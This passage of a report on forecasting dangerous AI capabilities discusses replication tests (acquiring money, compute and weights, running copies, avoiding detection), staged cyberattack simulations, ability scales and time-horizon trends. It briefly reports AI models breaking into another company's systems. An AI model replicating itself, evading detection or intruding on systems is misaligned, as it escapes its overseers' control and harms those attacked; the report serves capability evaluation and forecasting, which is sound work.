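Evaluators divide autonomous replication in the same way. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* as a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers several stages: obtaining money, computing power and a copy of a model's weights (its parameters), then getting the copy running on a new machine and keeping it there. One task is to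 pass the identity checks for a financial service. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. But the tests are simplified, and a real system would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

The best models did better at the early stages of replication than at the late ones, but Gemini's best skill was avoiding detection, which matters mainly in the later stages of an attack. A system may learn the parts of an operation in a different order from the one in which they are carried out. For example, it can learn how to stay on a machine without knowing how to buy computing power. Prerequisites predict only that a system won't be able to carry out the whole operation before it can do each part.

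### What later models did

That prediction has been correct for cyberattacks so far. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's tests of separate hacking skills. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of those tasks and was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. It finished the simulation in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation in three of ten.

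If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the formula p^k implies that a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would be easy to miss, but it would double the number of completed attacks. The formula also implies that the earlier version should have completed about 18 steps on average before failing or finishing, while AISI observed 22. With only ten attempts, that difference could easily be chance, as could the improvement from three successes to six.

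Which stage is limiting can change quickly. Exploiting flaws was Gemini's weakest skill in early 2025, yet Astra excelled at it in 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues identified a real obstacle for the model they tested, but their analysis did not indicate how soon another model would overcome it.

The evidence on replication is less direct. A model can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, without copying its own weights or keeping a copy running. The break-in therefore does not show that the later stages of RepliBench are no longer an obstacle.

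### From spelling tasks to whole attacks

Liu and colleagues knew the parts of most of their composite tasks because they had built the tasks themselves. Cyberattacks are not built from a known set of parts, so evaluators infer the parts from past attacks. These parts may not always be prerequisites. A model may find another route that skips a stage, and an attacker needs only one route that works. Someone else can also supply a part the model lacks. For example, a model that helps a wealthy criminal does not need to be able to earn money, although a model acting alone might.

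The models Liu and colleagues studied also differ from frontier agents. They had at most 13 billion parameters, and the study covered at most the first trillion tokens of training, as they learned to predict text. Developers of frontier agents further train them by rewarding success at chosen tasks, and give them software tools. What developers choose to reward could affect the order in which abilities appear more than anything in the text. A common order for capitalizing and translating words is encouraging, but only weak evidence that hacking skills will also arrive in a common order.

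Prerequisites also don't identify which composite abilities are worth watching. The 53 simple tasks give 2,809 ordered pairs and 148,877 ordered triples if repeats are allowed. Many of these combinations make no sense. For the rest, the rule implies only that each arrives no earlier than its parts, so people still have to decide which are dangerous.

A list of stages can also omit the ability that makes the difference. Suppose a system succeeds at each of 32 steps 80% of the time, so that it almost never completes the whole task. Now suppose it learns to notice when a step has failed and can try up to three times, with each attempt independent of the last. Its success on each step becomes:

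1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

It will then complete the whole task about 77% of the time (0.992^32), even though it is no better at any step on the first attempt. In a real attack, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the gain would often be smaller. But an evaluator who measured only first attempts would see no change.

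## Ability scales that predict performance on unseen tasks

Dividing a task into stages works only if somebody knows the stages. Rating how much the task demands of general abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry, doesn't require knowing them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) introduces a method for doing this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Unlike most capability maps, ADeLe comes with a test of its predictions, on tasks the researchers had held back.

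### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each a scale for one kind of demand. Eleven cover mental abilities, including logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes (ten simple sums instead of one, for example), which make it harder without requiring a different ability.

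Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and the rubrics give three example questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make level 3 in chemistry comparable with level 3 in logic, they tied the levels to how many people can answer such questions. For a question at level L, a random group of 10^L people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. If p is the share of people who can answer and n is the size of the group, then:

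1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.95, so p ≈ 3/n

That is about three people in 1,000 at level 3, and three in 100,000 at level 5. Unlike the lists of dangerous capabilities, ADeLe therefore has an ordering variable that does not depend on AI systems' scores. But Zhou and colleagues used these proportions as a rule of thumb while writing the rubrics, and did not test thousands of people. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, lists better calibration against human populations as future work.

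OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900, discussing the larger disagreements among themselves until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of correct answers at every level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. To stop other demands from distorting the result, they counted a question at level 3 in natural science, for example, only if none of its other demands was above 3. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

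Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer about half the questions at that level and more of the easier ones. It correctly answered 62% of the questions in this part of the test. Adding many more questions at level 5 could have pushed that percentage below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

This difference between a score and an ability helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives the example of a model that scores above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* attributes the contradictory claims to tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

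### Four abilities and one task

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction using a model that has four abilities and a task with four demands. The letters and the last row are this report's additions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

They predict that the model will fail because, as the table shows, its ability B is two levels too low. Raising B to 4, or finding a version of the task that demands only 2, would remove the shortfall.

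How confidently to predict failure depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues convert each margin into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), which gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% for the four abilities here. If the weakest ability decides the result, the chance of success is 12%. Using the geometric mean of the four instead gives 52%, and the ordinary average gives 67%.

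When Zhou and colleagues applied such formulas to real models, a setting between the geometric mean and the ordinary average worked best. This fits poorly with the view that abilities are strict prerequisites, under which a model missing one should fail the task however good its other abilities are. Errors in the ratings could produce the same result, though, because one bad rating can easily distort the output of a formula that relies on the largest shortfall.

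The main results come from random forests, which are programs that combine many decision trees. Each language model has a separate one, trained on that model's right and wrong answers. The program receives 19 numbers for each question: the 18 demands and the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. It estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

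### How accurate are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues compared the random forest with two predictors that use the text of the question. One was a small Llama model they had trained further to predict success or failure. The other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages below give more weight to stronger models.

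| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ADeLe did no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but it did better when the questions came from tasks or benchmarks missing from the training data. We would expect this if the scales describe something that tasks have in common, while the other predictors rely partly on the wording of particular tests.

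ADeLe's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model. AUROC does not measure this, but someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know that tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed roughly 80% of the time.

Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct. The AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

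Some of ADeLe's success has little to do with abilities. A random forest given only ratings of how unusual a question was, how much work it involved and how easy it was to guess reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. With only the other ratings, it reached 0.83 and 0.73, so the ability and knowledge scales provide most of the predictive information.

The predictions were weaker for the most capable model in the study, OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before answering. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Their explanation is plausible, but the weaker predictions are a serious limitation for anyone interested in the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than o1.

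### A new task is not a new model

ADeLe predicts how an already tested model will do on an unseen question, but not how a future model will do. The random forest for GPT-4o learned from GPT-4o's answers, and a model that has not been built yet has no answers to learn from.

A forecaster could try to predict the next model's ability profile and compare it with a task's demands. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against size for two model families and found that the largest model in each was only slightly better than the second largest. Extending those curves would have suggested that progress was slowing. But models trained to reason step by step did much better at logic without having to be larger, so a forecast based on size alone would have missed one of the main sources of progress.

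The scales also become unreliable at high ability levels, where forecasters need them most. Some profiles include abilities well above 5, although the test has few questions that hard. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumed point half of the total weight. An ability estimate of 7 therefore depends partly on an assumption about questions that weren't in the test. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

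Most dangerous capabilities are outside what ADeLe has tested so far. Its questions are in text and have answers that a program can check. It has no scale for planning and carrying out a long operation, although one is in progress, according to the forum post. The post also says the method assumes that superhuman systems will not have "very alien capabilities" that the literature on people, animals and machines has missed.

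Within those limits, ADeLe could still help evaluators choose which dangerous abilities to test for. They could rate the demands of a hazardous task that nobody has tried on current models. If a released model's ability profile meets every demand, the task deserves an urgent test. This would be a prediction about an ability nobody has observed yet, and it could be wrong, since the model might fail the task.

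### Taxonomies of human abilities

Google DeepMind's taxonomy instead compares AI systems with people. It is meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

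Evaluators would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for all ten faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where tests are most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The lack of tests for these faculties gives no reason to expect new abilities to appear there.

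Burnell and colleagues make one prediction, that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. The claim is testable but loose because it does not identify the tasks. They give examples, such as a system that struggles with long tasks because it cannot plan, but acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

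The main obstacle to sharper predictions is that the taxonomy rates systems but not tasks. If a system reasons better than 60% of people, we cannot tell whether it will pass a particular test until we know how much reasoning the test requires. ADeLe can predict this because it rates systems and tasks on the same scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and adds the results into a single score, with each ability contributing up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

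The total leaves out information needed to predict whether a system will succeed at a task. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, and so would one that scored 90% on each of the ten, but they would fail at different tasks. Even the separate scores can mislead, because systems work around their weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model that cannot store long-term memories can partly compensate by keeping a lot of text in its context window.

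Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier efforts that they think do not cover enough of human cognition or compare systems with people rigorously enough. Better coverage would make the profile more complete but would not make it a forecast, because both taxonomies describe a system's current abilities and neither has a rule for predicting which weakness will disappear next.

### Is there only one ability?

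AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a single general factor explains most of the differences between models, a forecaster could replace a detailed ability profile with one number and lose very little information. That number would also be much easier to extrapolate.

Factor analysis has not settled how many abilities language models have. In 2023 Burnell, who later led DeepMind's taxonomy work, and colleagues analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The following year, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in a different set of models. Zhou and colleagues think the difference in models probably explains the different results.

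A sample can easily exaggerate the general factor if it includes both very weak and very strong models. Suppose that models' general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, and that particular strengths and weaknesses add variation with a standard deviation of 5. The share of the variance that comes from general ability is then:

20² / (20² + 5²) = 94%

If we keep only the best models, and their general ability varies by just 5 points, its share of the variance falls to 5² / (5² + 5²), or 50%, even though the particular strengths are as large as before. A forecaster of dangerous abilities cares mostly about the best models, so a figure from a broad sample may be a poor guide to what a map could add.

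The general factor has nevertheless been useful for forecasting. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced the benchmark scores of dozens of public models to a few components, each a weighted combination of scores. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the largest of them alone for about 80%. Within a family of models built in the same way, each component rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used for training:

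component = a × log(computing power) + b

The numbers a and b differ between model families because some developers get more from the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict harder results, including GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks.

This method complements ADeLe because, according to Zhou and colleagues, it can predict a new model's overall score on a benchmark if the model belongs to a known family and the benchmark is already in the data. ADeLe can handle a new benchmark, but only for a model that has already been tested. Forecasting a new dangerous ability requires predicting how a new model will perform on a new task.

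Sloth, a method that Polo and colleagues published in 2024, makes it easier to forecast a new model's performance. It assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine performance on many benchmarks. These skills depend on model size and the amount of training data, and model families differ in how efficiently they turn those resources into skill. Since the families share the rest of the formula, results from one small model can be enough to predict how a larger model in the same family will perform. Sloth is a modest capability map, but it derives its skills from existing benchmark scores and doesn't predict undiscovered ones.

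In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the largest component of benchmark scores was again general capability. The second largest separated models that were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. Epoch AI named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which stood out for showing the first pattern. This component probably reflects developers' priorities more than any natural division of intelligence, and it could change whenever a company changes its training. It would still matter for forecasting cyberattacks, which depend much more on acting as an agent than on vision.

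### One difficulty rating against nineteen

Zhou and colleagues tested how much better their 19 ratings predict performance than a single difficulty rating. They asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then trained random forests on that rating alone. AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75 for all 19 ratings together. Using all 19 therefore gave a substantial gain of 0.11 on new tasks, but only about half that, 0.05, on new benchmarks.

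The average conceals a difference between types of model. The table shows AUROC on new benchmarks.

| Model | 19 ratings | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The detailed map added little or nothing for the last three models, which reason step by step. This supports those who prefer a single index. Leading models now work this way, so the results for GPT-4o and Llama probably overstate what the map would add today. Harder questions might restore some of its advantage, but that has yet to be shown.

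Most of the 19 ratings were also unnecessary for prediction. A random forest using only six of them reached 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the full set. The reason given in the forum post for keeping all the scales is that they explain in more detail why a model fails. That is a good reason for evaluators to keep them, but not for forecasters.

Even where 19 ratings predict success better than one, they do not prove that models have several separate abilities. If models differed only in general ability, and each question had a single true difficulty, 19 ratings could still outperform one rough guess at that difficulty by estimating it more accurately. To show that models have separate abilities, we need to find that different models struggle with different demands.

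ADeLe provides some evidence that a single index can't represent every kind of model correctly. The rating for logical reasoning was the second most useful for predicting the Llama models' results, but it was not among the ten most useful for the DeepSeek models, which had learned from a model trained to reason. Small DeepSeek models were relatively strong in logic and weak in knowledge, while large models without that training had more knowledge and weaker logic. Someone using only an index might wrongly conclude that a small model was too weak for a task that required a lot of reasoning but little knowledge.

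### Uneven success at AI research

OpenAI's records of its researchers' work show how much results can vary within one dangerous capability, automated AI research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Between January and August 2026, its researchers used agents more to build software and run experiments, but rarely for high-level planning. That does not show that the agents plan badly, since researchers may prefer to choose their own projects.

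Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI published some in November in a separate report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so the overall figure would have been a poor prediction for either type.

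We can express that difference in months. By the November report's figures, the odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose between March and October from 0.30 (23 to 77) to 0.85 (46 to 54), or 2.85 times. The odds for monitoring were 3.76 and the odds for serving code 0.33, a ratio of about 11. At the same rate of improvement, closing that gap would take:

7 months × ln 11.3 / ln 2.85 ≈ 16 months

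This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the two types of task were similar in length and would improve at the overall rate, and because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, a forecast of when AI will automate research could be wrong by more than a year for a particular part of the work, even if it is right about the average.

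The gap does not settle the argument about the general factor, because one type of task may be harder for every model. It would be stronger evidence for separate abilities if one model were better at monitoring and another were better at serving code. The forecaster would then need a separate trend for each ability. If the gap only reflects difficulty, the forecaster needs one trend in general ability and a good difficulty rating for each type of task.

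## How trend extrapolation works and how it has fared

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend that forecasters extrapolate. It measures how long the tasks an AI system completes at a stated success rate would take a human.

### From test results to a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. For example, recognising which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

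The agents failed more often on tasks that took people longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that we can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. This is the capability curve from psychological testing, but it orders tasks by how long they take people, a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI systems' results.

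The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. METR (2026) uses this formula for a success rate of p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold difference corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be about an hour. The curve still gives it a 23% chance of completing a 21-hour task. A company that needs dependable work would care about the one-hour horizon, but an attacker who can keep trying may be satisfied with a 23% chance.

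A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon may still fail at some tasks that people finish in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

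To get a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted the points well, which means that the horizon had grown exponentially. It had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line takes one formula:

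days needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues used the trend to estimate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because growth has not slowed yet and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. A forecaster who extends the exponential assumes that the slowdown will come after the target date.

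### One model, three dates

Small changes in the doubling time have large effects. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A working month is about 31 times Opus 4.5's horizon, or 4.97 doublings. Starting from its release and using the longest doubling time gives:

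196 × 4.97 ≈ 974 days

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon expected in September 2026 | One-month horizon expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |

The dates differ by 17 months, although all three trends start from the same model and come from the same organisation. The method doesn't determine which year to begin with. Using more years makes the line less sensitive to a few unusual models but slower to pick up a change of pace.

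The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's earlier set of tasks and 131 with the new set. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, may help explain why GPT-4's horizon changed so much. The time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls in that range, so a small change in its measured ability can change its horizon a lot.

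Errors in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for times that METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that error of 1.2 doublings would move a forecast by only about eight months at the slowest of the three rates and three and a half months at the fastest.

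### The update of November 2026

By late 2026 many of METR's tasks had become too easy for models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results, which were that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

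A working week is about 40 hours, and Astra came out in September, so the trend since 2024 was the closest of the three in the table. The trend since 2019 was too low by more than half. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times for one that doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January estimates, noted the faster rate but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. The November figures show no sign of that slowdown yet.

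Models did worse at tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for success, which is easy when a program can check the answer but much harder when nobody can tell for months whether a research direction was good.

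### Does work inside laboratories follow the curve?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's curve greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI performs tasks for their own staff. Naam compared the time horizons in this data with horizons he estimated for the same models from their scores on a general index. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

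Another study also suggests a gap between index scores and performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Forecasts depend on whether this gap stays constant. If horizons on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, they would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Kwa and colleagues found something like this on a small scale, with models doing worse on messier tasks but improving on them at a similar rate. Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

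OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks point the other way. Between March and October, the odds that its agents would complete a task of two to four hours rose 2.85 times. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tests, the 50% horizon grew by:

2.85^(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4 times in seven months

That is a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure. The calculation is rough, since researchers may have handed over different tasks in October than in March. High success rates are also hard to reach when nobody has checked beforehand that the tasks can be done as described. If a quarter of them could not, no agent would reach an 80% success rate, whatever the length of the tasks. Naam makes a convincing case that laboratory work is well behind the benchmark, but a weaker case that it is improving much more slowly.

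### How the forecasts turned out

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. Those arguments suggested that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, when he was writing, but GPT-5's was only a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but without the large jump the arguments suggested.

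Forecasts for 2026 mostly erred in the opposite direction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made hers on January 14, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

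Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured. A model released in September reached about 40 hours, matching her original 80th percentile almost four months early. If growth continues from there at METR's latest rate, the horizon would be about 85 hours by the end of December, so her revised forecast may prove closer than her first but still somewhat high.

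Cotra's first forecast failed because it gave too little weight to the recent trend. On the tasks METR was using at the time, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024. Extending that rate from Opus 4.5 would have given a horizon of about 62 hours by the end of 2026. But the faster rate was based on few models, and a cautious forecaster in January had good reason to suspect it would not last.

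Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a much wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
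| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

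Todd's explanation for his errors resembles Cotra's. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The misses in the table are partly the same mistake repeated, since progress on all these measures sped up together, but they are still evidence that experienced forecasters tend to give too little weight to a recent acceleration.

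Forecasters have also underestimated how soon a dangerous ability would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Most of the experts expected it to take until after 2030 for an AI model to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. By the time the study appeared, further tests had shown that o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team. The error mattered because the experts thought AI with such abilities would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

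That was a failure of the experts' judgement, since they were not extending a published series of scores. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models had already surpassed experts at laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024. Someone who had plotted those results would probably have predicted an earlier date.

Even the most aggressive models of AI progress have sometimes underestimated its pace. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of that size from AI less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

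Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to estimate when AI would surpass the best human AI researchers. The trend in "research taste", roughly how well a system chooses what to try, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research was automated gave late 2027, and its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. A fuller model that also allowed automation to accelerate further progress gave February 2027. The forecasters broadly agreed about the evidence, and these dates differ mainly because they extended different quantities.

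### Trends in hacking

Hacking has the best series of measurements of any dangerous ability. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it reported a doubling every few months. The method is the same as METR's and has the same difficulty, which is that a forecaster who extended the older rate would have expected models to complete longer tasks later than they did.

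A single model can depart from the trend. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model had made a comparable practical advance at finding them. A single curve for hacking would have hidden this difference, so a forecaster would have needed to track finding and exploiting flaws separately.

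An error of seven months is small in a forecast about the next decade but large for a company preparing safeguards, because OpenAI's models took seven months or less to go from High to Critical in hacking. A trend curve can be accurate on average over several years and still give very little warning of the particular model that crosses a dangerous threshold.

### When there is nothing to extend

Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend for an ability that nobody measures, and a single measurement is not enough either. Models scored zero on METR's test-design task, which gives a level but no rate of improvement, and zero cannot be plotted on METR's logarithmic scale. Ng's 2016 rule about one-second tasks also gave no rate. A general factor accounts for much of the difference between models, so a forecaster can apply the trend in a broad index to a new test, but only after some results show what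 index score the test requires.

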